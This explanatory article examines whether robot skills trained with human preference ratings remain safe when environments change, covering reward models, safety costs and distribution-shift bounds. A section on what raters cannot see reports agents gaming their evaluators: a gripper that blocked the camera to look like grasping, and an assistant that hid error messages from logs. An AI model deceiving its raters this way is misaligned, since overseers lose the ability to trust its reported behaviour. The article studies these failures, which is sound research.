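# Do Skills Approved by Human Raters Stay Safe in New Environments?

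## Learned skills and how human ratings shape them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. People usually design the reward for a particular task. In unsupervised skill discovery, the agent practises without a task or a reward designed for one, and learns a range of behaviours, called skills, that it can use in later tasks. These skills tend to include dangerous behaviours as well as useful ones, so some researchers have people rate the agent's behaviour during training to steer it away from what the raters judge unsafe.

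Human raters judge skills in one training environment, usually a simulation, but an agent may later use those skills on a different floor plan, under different physics, or for a job that nobody had in mind. Whether the skills stay safe depends on the details of the training, which are easiest to follow in an example with one robot in one room.

### One robot in one room

In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) simulated a circular room with four hazardous patches of floor. The robot is a moving point that starts in the centre, and walls keep it inside the room. Each run, or episode, lasts 75 steps.

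The state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, here the robot's two coordinates. The action $a$ is what the agent does next, here a step with a direction and length. The transition dynamics $p(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. In this room the dynamics are deterministic. Ice on the floor would change them without changing the map. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, in practice a neural network that takes the state and outputs a probability for each action.

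Researchers can get many behaviours, called skills, from one network by adding a second input, a code $z$, and writing the policy as $\pi(a \mid s,z)$. The training program draws a value of $z$ at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. The robot might go to the north wall with one value and east in an arc with another.

The safety cost is a count or sum of violations. If the robot spends 6 of its 75 steps on hazardous floor, a plain count gives a cost of 6. Experimenters often use this number only to evaluate the result, but they can also use it in training. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), robots learn skills in the real world, where a fall can break them. The user writes a cost function that is zero or negative exactly when the robot is in a hand-defined set of safe states, and training keeps each skill's expected total cost at or below zero. This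 works when someone can define the safe states beforehand. Ratings are meant for cases where nobody can, but a person can still recognise unsafe behaviour on seeing it.

Hussonnois and his co-authors also built a harder version of the room in Safety Gymnasium, a 2023 benchmark suite for reinforcement learning with safety costs. Their square Hazard-Room again contains four hazards, and each episode lasts 200 steps. They used five robots: a simple point, two kinds of car, and the legged robots Doggo and Ant. These robots receive lidar readings of the hazards, so a policy can respond to the hazards themselves, whereas in the round room it can respond only to locations.

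### Why practise without a task, and what goes wrong

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) gives several reasons for learning skills before there is a task. When the only reward is at a distant goal, an agent that moves at random may rarely find it. Reward functions are hard to write, and when a person has to judge each attempt, judging takes far more effort than simulated practice. Skills learned in advance also shorten a long task, because a controller, a higher-level policy that picks which skill to run at each moment, has fewer decisions to make than a policy that chooses every movement. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes recent work on skill discovery that follows this two-stage approach of learning skills first and then adding a controller.

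Without a task, something else has to supply the reward. The method of Eysenbach and his co-authors, known as DIAYN after the paper's title, rewards skills for being distinguishable. A second network, the discriminator $q(z \mid s)$, estimates from the current state which code is running, and the agent receives

$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability with which the training program draws that code. With six equally likely skills, a state that identifies the code with certainty earns $\log 6 \approx 1.79$. A state that is equally common under all six earns nothing. In a simple two-dimensional box, six skills trained in this way moved apart from one another.

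The formula has no term for hazards. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that in grid worlds the best solution divides the states evenly among the skills, so a cell containing a pit is assigned to a skill like any other cell. On a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, the method produced skills for running forwards and backwards at various speeds, as well as for doing flips and falling over.

Distinguishability alone need not send a robot far, though. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, showed that DIAYN on the four-legged Ant merely strikes different poses on the spot, since small differences in posture are enough for the discriminator. Their own method, LSD, rewards distance. It learns a map $\phi$ from states to a space with the same dimensions as $z$, and pays

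$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z$$

at each step, under the constraint that $\phi$ may not place two states further apart than they really are. Because of the constraint, the agent cannot raise its reward by stretching the map. It has to travel.

Suppose that $\phi$ returns the robot's coordinates and that $z$ points east. The reward for each step is then the eastward distance gained. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the robot's net eastward movement, which depends only on where it starts and ends. A path across a hazard therefore gets the same total reward as a path around it to the same spot, but the detour takes longer. A robot with a limited number of steps, or with a discount on later rewards (standard in these methods), does better by driving straight through. Hussonnois and colleagues report that the discovery reward in their own experiments "encourages crossing unsafe regions".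 In the Hazard-Room, they hid the lidar readings from $\phi$ because the robots otherwise learned dull, static skills, so the diversity reward there took no account of where the hazards were.

METRA (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) keeps LSD's reward but measures the distance between two states as the smallest number of steps from one to the other, a definition that still makes sense when the agent sees only camera images. The reward still pushes the agent outward. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) points out that a robot's position has no upper limit, so skills can maximise the reward simply by heading off in different directions. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) adds that such skills move as fast as they can, which may be undesirable in itself.

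*Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly. When trained with METRA, its four-legged robot mostly moved by rolling. In another test, the left half of a simulated world was declared hazardous and the right half safe. METRA, which was given no information about the difference, spread its skills over both halves. When the researchers supplied that information through eight short videos, four of desirable behaviour and four of undesirable, the skills largely stayed on the safe side. So a modest amount of human input can redirect the search for skills, at least in the world where the input came from.

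### From two clips to a reward

Most work on human ratings uses comparisons instead of videos. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for agents with a single task. The training program cuts recordings of the agent into one- to two-second clips and shows a rater two at a time. The rater picks the better clip, calls a tie, or declines to compare them. If the rater declines, the program discards the pair.

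A neural network, the reward model $\hat r(s,a)$, then learns to account for the choices. It assigns a score to each state and action, and the program adds up the scores over a clip. To get from scores to choices one needs a preference model, an assumed rule that links what a rater values to what the rater picks. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It puts the probability that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 at

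$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the summed scores. Chess ratings rest on the same idea: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Say the robot skirts a hazard in clip 1 and drives over it in clip 2, and the half-trained reward model gives them totals of 2.0 and 0.5. Then

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0} + e^{0.5}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 1.65} \approx 0.82.$$

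The model predicts that a rater will choose the detour with probability 0.82. Training compares this prediction with the actual choice using the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen clip. If the rater picks the detour, the loss is $-\log 0.82 \approx 0.20$. If the rater picks the crossing, it is $-\log 0.18 \approx 1.70$. The program adjusts the network to lower the total loss over all comparisons, and the adjustment is strongest where the prediction was most wrong. In this example, choosing the crossing pushes on the gap between the two totals about four and a half times as hard as choosing the detour.

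A reward model fitted to comparisons predicts which of two behaviours a rater will prefer, using only the difference between their total rewards. Totals of 12.0 and 10.5 give a 0.82 probability that the rater prefers the first behaviour, and so would any other totals with the same difference. The scores therefore rank behaviours, but they have no natural zero below which a behaviour counts as unsafe.

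The agent next trains on the reward model's scores as if they were an ordinary reward, its behaviour changes, and the rater receives fresh clips. Repeating this cycle matters because the agent moves on to situations that the earlier clips did not cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true goal. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless identical rallies. This happened within a single unchanged game. A new environment raises the same difficulty, with no rater there to judge further clips.

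The method did well when ratings were collected throughout training. With about 700 comparisons from people, it nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, given in under an hour, it taught a one-legged robot to do backflips. The researchers also tested the method with a simulated rater, a programmed formula that supplies the ratings in place of a person. Theirs always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Simulated raters are inexpensive and consistent, and much of the later work on skills relies on them.

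### Adding the ratings to the search for skills

A few years later, *Skill Preferences* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) used human preferences to extract skills from existing recordings for a simulated kitchen robot. In *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023) used preferences to guide the search for skills. They argued that an agent without context treats every part of its environment as equally relevant, so a cooking robot exploring what it can do with a knife might discover how to injure someone. Their method rescales the reward learned from preferences to run from 0 to 1 and looks for skills only among states that score above a threshold.

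That restricts where skills go and leaves open how they get there. In the room with hazards, a skill could end on approved floor after crossing a hazard on the way. The 2025 method by the same three researchers, HaSD, scores every step by training on a weighted sum of the learned reward and LSD's diversity reward:

$$r = \alpha\, \hat r(s,a) + (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z.$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the ratings count, and Hussonnois and colleagues used 0.2 in most of their experiments. Suppose that driving across a hazard earns 1 unit more diversity reward over an episode than going around it. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the reward model has to score the crossing more than 5 units below the detour for the detour to earn more in total. The diversity reward can therefore outweigh a rater's disapproval if that disapproval is mild or poorly learned. Early in training the robot hardly does anything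 worth comparing, so the researchers keep $\alpha$ at zero for an initial period and train it on diversity alone, which does no harm in a simulation.

In the newest work in this line, *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) change the rater's task from comparing clips to naming the type of behaviour in a single clip, such as running or jumping, or marking it irrelevant. They argue that this is more efficient because, as the number of behaviour types grows, the chance that a comparison is informative about a relevant type shrinks in proportion, while the chance for a label stays about the same. The experiments again use simulated feedback.

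### From the rater to another room

An approved skill is one that the ratings, or a reward model trained on them, favour in the training environment. Its safety in any other environment depends on each step in turn, from the rater's judgement to the labels, the reward model, the policy and the new environment.

A rater can misjudge a skill because the clip doesn't show the harm. Christiano and his co-authors removed the penalty on large motor torques from their simulated tasks because a person watching cannot see torque, so a rater might well approve a gait that wears out the joints. A mismatch between the reward or ratings and what people want is called reward misspecification.

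Even when raters judge soundly, their labels can misrepresent that judgement, because they make slips or choose by a different rule than the preference model assumes. Christiano's team allowed for slips by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time.

Reward misidentification occurs when a reward model relies on features that are not the reason for the human ratings. This can happen even if the model reproduces every rating. For example, if every hazard in the training room lay on dark floor, a model could fit the ratings perfectly by giving dark floor low scores. It would then give a high score to a hazard on pale floor.

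The policy can learn the wrong goal even when the reward model is right. If the safe routes in training all led north-east, a robot might drive north-east in any building, steering smoothly around the furniture, whether or not that route is safe. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

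Finally, the new environment can differ from the old one in ways that no rating covered, a difference called distribution shift. The point robot in the round room receives only its coordinates, so if someone moved the four hazards, it would follow the same approved paths even if they now crossed a hazard.

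## What a rater's approval shows

People usually infer that an approved skill is safe because raters watched the robot and preferred that behaviour. Even in the room where the ratings took place, this inference holds only if four things are true.

1. The rater could see everything that matters for safety.
2. The rater judged the whole behaviour, including the route as well as the end point.
3. The rater judged safety alone, without trading it against some other goal.
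4. The rater saw enough runs to catch failures that happen rarely.

A careful and honest rater can still fall short on any of these.

### What raters cannot see

OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), about a paper by Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned instead to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, and the raters approved because this looked like grasping from that angle. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

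That remedy depended on somebody noticing the trick. It also doesn't help with quantities that cameras don't record, such as the motor torques in the simulated tasks that Christiano's team used.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed the problem mathematically. In their model the agent has full access to the state, while the rater sees only observations, such as camera images or a log file. The rater forms a belief about what really happened and compares runs by their expected return under that belief. The return $G$ is the total true reward of a run. Suppose that each run $\vec s$ produces a definite observation $O(\vec s)$, and that the rater, on seeing it, gives probability $B(\vec s\,' \mid O(\vec s))$ to the possibility that the run was $\vec s\,'$. A standard reward model then learns, up to a constant,

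$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s\,'} B(\vec s\,' \mid O(\vec s))\, G(\vec s\,').$$

This is the return that the run appears to have, and the agent trains to maximise it.

In a made-up example, a room with hazards has a pillar, and behind the pillar is a hazardous patch that the camera cannot see. A detour in full view has a return of 10. The short cut behind the pillar would have a return of 12 on clean floor, but crossing the patch lowers the return by 6, so its true return is 6. The rater sees the robot vanish behind the pillar and reappear. If the rater thinks there is a 0.2 probability that it crossed a hazard there, the short cut's expected return is $12 - 0.2 \times 6 = 10.8$, which is higher than the detour's. Under the Bradley-Terry rule the rater picks the short cut with probability 0.69, and training on many such choices teaches the robot to take it. The detour has the higher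 expected return only if the rater thinks the probability of a hazard is above one third.

Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if the rater overestimates its return by more, on average, than the reference policy's return, and its apparent return is also higher. In the example, the rater overestimates the return of the shortcut by 4.8 and does not overestimate that of the detour. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

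The opposite failure is overjustification, in which a policy gives up true reward to reduce the rater's underestimates. Suppose the floor behind the pillar is clean, so the shortcut has a true return of 12, but the rater thinks there is a 50% chance of a hazard there. The shortcut then appears to have a return of 9, and the robot learns the longer route in full view. This failure is less serious for safety because the robot wastes time but harms nothing.

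Lang and his co-authors proved that, when observations are deterministic, a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't the best must show at least one of the two faults. The faults are judged relative to any truly best policy that does not also look best.

The researchers tested the theory with simulated raters and a software assistant that installed packages and could hide its error messages from the log. When the raters put too little weight on the possibility of hidden errors, the trained assistant hid them, and the threshold matched the theory's prediction. The researchers then gave the training program an exact description of the rater's beliefs. With it, the program produced the best policy in three of four cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation left the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed error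 messages, so the program could not learn the separate values of those two outcomes from any number of ratings.

In the skill-discovery experiments of Hussonnois and colleagues, the simulated rater computes its scores from the robot's true position at every step. Nothing is hidden from it, so results from it do not test this part of the argument.

### Destinations, routes and excerpts

A rater who sees everything a robot does may still judge too little of it. In Controlled Diversity with Preference (CDP), a 2023 method by Hussonnois and colleagues, ratings determine where skills may end but not how the robot gets there. The simulated rater scored how close the robot was to a goal. When the goal was in the top right corner of a room, a low approval threshold let skills end far from the corner, while a high threshold kept them near it.

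The gap appeared when Hussonnois and colleagues later ran CDP in the round room with four fixed hazards. CDP found various destinations on safe floor, but some of its routes there went against the rater's preference.

HaSD scores every step, but its raters still see only excerpts. In the round room a clip lasts 25 steps, a third of an episode, and a clip that ends one step before a hazard looks safe. This does little harm when hazards stay in fixed places, because other clips will show the agent crossing the hazard and the reward model can learn a low score for that location. Short clips are a bigger problem when damage builds up, as when a motor overheats after a minute of hard running. No short clip shows the fault, and a reward model that adds up separate scores for each step cannot represent it unless the state includes something like the motor's temperature.

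One of the HaSD experiments showed a harmless version of this limit. The researchers wanted the robot to learn L-shaped paths, so they programmed a rater that preferred right-angled turns. Turns are easy to see in a drawing of a path, but the robot's state was only its current position, which has no angle. The researchers had to give both the policy and the reward model the last three positions before the robot could learn the preference. Even a sound judgement about a whole path can shape the skill only if the reward model's inputs contain the information that the judgement depends on.

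Christiano and colleagues found that comparing longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation. In the video game Qbert, the agent never got past the first level when it learned from real people's ratings, and the researchers suspected that short clips of that game were confusing. They settled on the shortest clips for which rating time grew in proportion to length. This length makes good use of raters' time, but it wasn't chosen to match how long a dangerous behaviour takes to unfold.

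### Safety traded against distance

The simulated rater in HaSD's round room stands in for a person who prefers paths that "travel as far as possible from the initial position while avoiding unsafe regions". Hussonnois and colleagues turned this sentence into a score for each step,

$$r_t = \lVert x_t - x_0 \rVert + \lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert - \mathbb{1}[x_t \in \text{hazard}],$$

where $x_t$ is the robot's position at step $t$ and $x_0$ is its starting point. The first term is the distance from the start, the second is the length of the latest step, and the last subtracts 1 if the robot is in a hazard.

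In the sentence, avoiding unsafe regions reads like a condition. In the formula it has a price, and a robot that gets far enough away can afford it. Take two invented clips of 25 steps each, both with steps of length 0.04. In the safe clip the robot is on average 0.5 units from its starting point, so it scores $25 \times 0.5 + 25 \times 0.04 = 13.5$. In the other clip the robot is on average 0.7 units away, which would give 18.5, but it spends three steps in a hazard and ends up with 15.5. The gap is 2, so under the Bradley-Terry rule the rater prefers the hazardous clip with probability

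$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.88.$$

A simulated rater that always picks the higher total would choose it every time.

The same researchers wrote a different formula for the Hazard-Room. It drops the step length, subtracts 100 for each step in a hazard, and subtracts 10 for passing through a wall. This formula reverses the result for the same two clips.

| Clip | Steps in a hazard | Round-room score | Hazard-Room score |
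|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on safe floor | 0 | 13.5 | 12.5 |
| Goes further, crosses a hazard | 3 | 15.5 | −282.5 |

A rater with the second formula would almost never choose the crossing. With the round-room formula, the preferred clip changes once the penalty exceeds about 1.67 per step. Although both formulas are attempts to express nearly the same sentence, approval by one rater means something quite different from approval by the other.

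Hussonnois and colleagues measured alignment, their term for how well skills matched human preferences, with the same formula that supplied the ratings. A skill can therefore score high on alignment in the round room despite spending some time in hazards, so a separate count of safety violations is better evidence of safety.

The method doesn't require the rater to care about safety, only to say which of two paths better fits an instruction. The researchers used the same procedure to make a robot favour the north-east of the room and to make robots push a box as far as possible.

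### Better than the alternative

Comparisons also don't show whether a clip is safe enough, even when the rater cares only about safety. If one clip spends three steps in a hazard and the other ten, a sensible rater prefers the first, although three steps may still be too many. Early in training, when many clips cross hazards, the preferred clips may just be the least bad ones available. Letting raters decline a comparison does not help much, because the training program discards those pairs.

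Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. They also ran a test without people, training the reward model either on each clip's true total reward or only on which of two clips had the higher total. In the simulated robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the Atari games, neither kind of feedback was better across the board.

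Semantically Relevant Skill Discovery (SRSD), a 2026 method by Hussonnois and colleagues, returns to absolute judgements, with raters labelling each clip separately. They don't have to choose the better of two bad clips, but the label concerns the kind of behaviour. The label "running" fits a robot that runs across a hazard as well as one that runs around it, unless raters are told to treat dangerous running as irrelevant.

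The tests of SRSD did not explore that possibility. The relevant behaviours were standard benchmark tasks for four simulated walking and running robots, and trips to chosen sectors of a round room. The researchers measured how well the skills performed those tasks and covered those sectors. With four or more sectors, skills trained on comparisons covered some of them poorly, while skills trained on labels covered them more evenly, in tests with up to sixteen sectors. Labels seem to work better for teaching many types of behaviour, but a result about safety would require raters to label whether each clip is acceptable.

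### How much safer the rated skills were

In the round room, ratings changed what the robot learned. Hussonnois and colleagues sampled 2,000 skills from policies trained in five runs. Skills from LSD, the method that rewards distance and uses no ratings, spread over the entire room, including the hazards. HaSD's skills covered much of the safe floor and avoided the hazardous patches.

The researchers then tested the skills on a navigation task. The robot started at a random safe point and had to reach a random safe goal. A controller chose a new skill at every step and was rewarded only for reaching the goal, with no information about hazards. The four hazards did not move. Before the task, the researchers retrained the skills with random starting points so that the change in starting position would not cause problems.

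The tests included SMERL, a 2020 method that first learns to do well on a known reward and then looks for different ways of doing so. Here it had direct access to the simulated rater's formula. Another version, SMERL+PbRL, learned the reward from comparisons, as HaSD does. The table gives averages over nine runs with 1,000 goals.

| Method | Guidance while learning skills | Goals reached | Safety cost |
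|---|---|---|---|
| HaSD | Comparisons | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| LSD | None | 99.5% | 12.01 |
| SMERL+PbRL | Comparisons | 68.9% | 3.86 |
| SMERL | The rater's formula | 75.6% | 9.49 |
| DIAYN | None | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD's cost was 44% lower than LSD's, while the share of goals reached fell by one percentage point. The reported spread is about 0.5 for HaSD and 0.3 for LSD, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that ratings can make skills safer in the environment where the rater judged them. It is also evidence against treating approved skills as safe, because a robot using HaSD's skills still incurred more than half of LSD's cost.

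SMERL+PbRL had the lowest cost but missed almost a third of its goals. Its low cost may come partly from covering less of the room, although DIAYN reached the fewest goals and had by far the highest cost. SMERL's result is surprising because it had access to the rater's exact formula but still had a higher cost than both methods that learned from comparisons. The formula lets distance make up for hazards, which may have contributed, but this cannot be the whole explanation because the comparisons came from the same formula.

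In the Hazard-Room, LSD failed to learn useful skills with one of the car robots and both legged robots. Its skills had a low safety cost because these robots hardly went anywhere. A low cost is evidence of hazard avoidance only if the robot moves enough to meet hazards.

### How many ratings, and from whom

In the round room, HaSD's alignment score fell as Hussonnois and colleagues reduced the number of ratings, and with 40 ratings it was about as low as LSD's. The rater's preferences had not changed, and the robot was still trained with a reward model built from them. Someone could truthfully call the resulting skills "trained with human feedback", although the feedback had made almost no difference.

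The researchers list ten rating sessions of 128 comparisons each as their usual settings for the round room, or 1,280 comparisons in total. Each comparison shows the rater two 25-step clips, so the rater sees at most 64,000 steps, or 6.4% of a million-step training run. At the listed intervals, the last session would come at about step 138,000. The policy keeps changing for the remaining 86% of training, guided by a reward model that gets no new ratings, and the rater never sees the finished skills.

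Nearly all of these ratings came from a formula. As a check, the researchers themselves made 1,400 comparisons in an hour, or about 2.6 seconds each, using still images of paths from earlier training runs. A reward model trained on their answers then supplied the ratings for a new set of skills. These skills were trained with a variant of HaSD that takes the weight on the ratings as an input, so a user can choose a more cautious or more varied set after training. They scored similarly to skills trained with the formula on a combined measure of variety and alignment, though the researchers describe the process as noisier.

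This makes it plausible that human raters can replace the formula in a simple room. However, these raters had designed the task and knew what the robot should do. They also rated drawings of the robot's path, which are enough when the robot is a moving point and the only danger is being in the wrong place. A drawing of a legged robot's path would not show a stumble or a hard landing.

Hussonnois and colleagues repeated the check for SRSD in 2026 with 400 human labels, which they gave in about twenty minutes. The skills looked much like those from simulated labels, even though the human and simulated labels disagreed 30% of the time. Some of the disagreement came from randomness built into the simulated rater, but the researchers thought more of it came from a difference in standards. The simulated rater rejected paths that ended just outside a target region, while people often accepted them.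 This leniency is harmless for a target, but people who were equally lenient about the edge of a hazard would approve paths that clip it.

SRSD performed fairly well with a simulated rater that made mistakes 10% of the time, but when more than half of the labels were wrong, its skills were clearly worse before further training. Random mistakes partly cancel out as labels accumulate, but a rater who habitually forgives clipped edges pushes the reward model in the same direction every time.

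Christiano and colleagues provide a better test of ordinary raters, because most of their ratings came from contractors who knew nothing about the method. Each contractor read one or two sentences about the task and took three to five seconds per comparison. In the robot tasks, their ratings ranged from half as efficient as simulated ratings to equally efficient. In the Atari games, they often did about as well as a set of simulated ratings that was 40% smaller. The researchers suggested that errors, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of rating might explain the shortfall.

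In one case, the four-legged Ant robot learned more from real raters than from ratings simulated with the formula. The contractors who rated it were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. People can thus supply useful information that a formula lacks, although here that information came from the instructions. None of these tasks measured safety or involved crowds of raters with conflicting standards.

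### What a thousand clean runs establish

Suppose that raters do everything right. They see the full state, watch entire runs, judge only safety, and find no violation in $n$ runs. If the true probability of a violation is $p$ per run and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

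$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the violation rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. In a building where robots make 10,000 runs a day, that rate would mean about 30 violations a day. To bring the limit down to 0.01%, raters would need 30,000 clean runs. Christiano's contractors spent three to five seconds on each short clip, and even at that pace, watching 30,000 runs would take 25 to 42 hours. A deliberate search for failures can find rare ones with fewer runs.

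The calculation needs a yes-or-no verdict on every run, which comparisons do not provide. A skill that wins 1,000 comparisons may have entered a hazard in all of them if the alternatives were worse. The result is also weaker if raters overlook violations. If they notice only half, the upper limit on the violation rate after 1,000 runs with no reported violations is about 0.6%.

Independent observations are hard to get. In the round room, the dynamics are deterministic and the robot starts in the centre. If the policy also chooses its actions without randomness, a thousand runs of one skill all follow the same path and count as a single observation. Varying the skill code or the starting point gives more information. But skills from one network share its weights, so a single flaw can affect hundreds of them, and the 2,000 skills in the round-room test came from only five training runs.

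The policy must also stay fixed while the raters watch. Clips from the middle of training show an earlier policy, so only runs of the finished skills count towards the thousand. Those runs must also come from the conditions in which the robot will work. If someone moves a hazard or loads the robot with extra weight, the limit those runs put on the violation rate no longer applies.

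## What can change between training and use

A clean record in one room is evidence about another room only if the same runs happen there and have the same consequences. Either condition can fail, and writing out the probability of a run makes it easier to see how. A run $\tau$ lists the states, sensor readings, skill codes and actions from start to finish. Its probability is

$$P(\tau) = \mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} O(o_t \mid s_t)\; c(z_t \mid \text{past})\; \pi(a_t \mid o_t, z_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

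Here $\mu$ gives the probability of each starting state, and $O$ gives the probability of each sensor reading $o$ in a state $s$. The rule $c$ picks the skill code based on what has happened so far. In training, $c$ draws one code at the start and keeps it, but in later use a controller may pick a new code at every step. The policy $\pi$ and the dynamics $p$ are unchanged, except that the policy now receives sensor readings instead of the true state.

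### Six kinds of change

A change in starting state alters only $\mu$. A change in observation alters $O$, so the same situation produces different readings. A change in dynamics alters $p$, so the same action in the same state has different results. A change in task alters what the user wants done, and therefore the rule $c$ that sequences the skills.

The layout (the positions of hazards, walls and objects) has no factor of its own in the product. If the state includes a map of the surroundings, a new layout is a new kind of starting state, though it helps to treat the robot's position separately from its surroundings. In the round room, the state holds only the robot's coordinates. Moving a wall changes $p$ because the robot now stops somewhere else, but moving a hazard doesn't change any factor in the product.

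Learning changes $\pi$ even if nobody touches the environment, and it can take the robot to states that nobody rated.

| What changes | Navigation example | Locomotion example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The robot starts beside a wall instead of in the centre | The robot starts on its side instead of on its feet |
| Layout | A hazardous patch moves across the room | A gap appears in a solid track |
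| Observation | Dust on the lidar shortens its readings | A knee sensor drifts by five degrees |
| Dynamics | The floor ices over | The robot carries a heavy load |
| Task | A controller sends the robot to a particular shelf | A user asks for a speed that training never included |
| Policy, through learning | After the last ratings, the robot finds a short cut through a doorway | After the last ratings, a walk turns into a gallop |

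In practice, these kinds of change can occur together. Tubes hanging from a ceiling change the layout, and if they are too thin for the lidar to detect, they also make its readings wrong. Separating the kinds is still useful because ratings collected in one room can provide a good deal of evidence about some of them but none about others.

### From a violation rate in training to one in use

Suppose that people watched the finished skills in training conditions and found that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs violate safety. Suppose also that no run is more than $W$ times as likely in use as in training, so that $P_{\text{use}}(\tau) \le W\,P_{\text{train}}(\tau)$ for every $\tau$. Adding this up over the set $V$ of runs that contain a violation gives

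$$P_{\text{use}}(V) = \sum_{\tau \in V} P_{\text{use}}(\tau) \;\le\; W \sum_{\tau \in V} P_{\text{train}}(\tau) = W\varepsilon.$$

After 1,000 clean runs, the violation rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Suppose those runs started from 100 squares of floor, each equally likely, but in use the robot always starts from one of the five squares beside its charging dock. The robot started from each of those five squares 1% of the time in training and now does so 20% of the time. The other factors cancel, so $W = 20$ and the bound on the violation rate rises from 0.3% to 6%. In a building with 10,000 runs a day, the bound rises from 30 violations a day to 600.

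Only 5% of the training runs started beside the dock, but every run in use starts there. If 6% of the dock runs in training went wrong and no others did, the overall violation rate would be 0.3% in training and 6% in use. If the violations all came from runs that started elsewhere, the rate in use would be zero. The bound covers the worst case, 6%, because nobody knows which starts lead to violations. To keep the limit in use at 0.3%, the raters would need a limit of 0.015% in training, which takes 20,000 clean runs.

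The bound is much weaker for changes in dynamics, because the probability ratios multiply from step to step. If icy patches make some next positions 10% more likely than before, a run of 75 steps can become $1.1^{75} \approx 1{,}270$ times as likely. Multiplying 0.3% by 1,270 gives more than 100%, so the bound no longer rules anything out. The ratios also compound when learning shifts the policy's action probabilities a little at every step. Slightly icy floors may still be safe, but this bound can't be used to show it.

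Sometimes no finite $W$ satisfies the condition. In the round room, every training episode starts in the centre, so a run that starts by the wall has probability zero in training. If such a run has any chance of happening in use, the condition requires that positive probability to be at most $W \times 0$, which is zero. The violation rate for these runs could be anything up to 100%, even if runs from the centre had no violations. Hussonnois and colleagues avoided this problem in their navigation test by retraining the skills with random starts.

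If only a small share $\delta$ of the runs in use involve situations that were impossible in training, we can still limit the share of runs with violations to $W\varepsilon + \delta$ by counting all of those unfamiliar runs as violations. For example, if familiar runs contribute at most 6% and unfamiliar runs make up 2%, the limit is 8%. However, $\delta$ is hard to know beforehand because any estimate of it leaves out the situations nobody thought of.

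### Moving one hazard

The bound also requires the set $V$ to stay the same, so a run that was harmless in training must still be harmless in use. Moving a hazard breaks this requirement without changing $W$.

In the round room used by Hussonnois and colleagues, the robot observes only coordinates, so the reward model in effect learns a map of that one room, with low rewards where the hazards were when raters compared clips. Suppose two approved skills have equal scores, one driving west and the other north, both over clean floor. If someone then moves a hazardous patch from the east side onto the western route, the robot spends six steps crossing it, but the scores stay equal because the route's coordinates haven't changed.

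The reward model's inputs haven't changed, so it gives the western route the same score as before. It predicts a 50% chance that a rater would choose the northern route over the western one. But the simulated rater's formula now subtracts 6 from the western route, and under the Bradley-Terry rule a rater with those values would choose north with probability 0.998. The model also still gives low scores to the clean floor in the east. The western skill's violation rate was zero, but the skill now crosses a hazard in every run, even though each run has the same probability as before and $W$ equals 1.

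More ratings from the old room would, if anything, make this worse, because they would fit the reward model more closely to conditions that no longer hold. Further training in the new room wouldn't help either if the old reward model still supplied the rewards. Somebody has to collect ratings after the move, or the robot has to be able to perceive what moved.

If the robot can sense its distance to each hazard, a reward model could learn to give low scores whenever the nearest one is close, and this rule would still work when the hazards are in different places. The policy would need the same readings to act on the rule. But the reward model could fit the ratings equally well by memorising the training room, because the distances to four fixed hazards identify the robot's position about as well as coordinates do. Raters could tell the two rules apart only by comparing clips from rooms with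 the hazards in different places.

The Hazard-Room robots had lidar readings of the hazards, but Hussonnois and colleagues sampled 1,000 skills for each robot in the room where it had trained, with the hazards in the same places.

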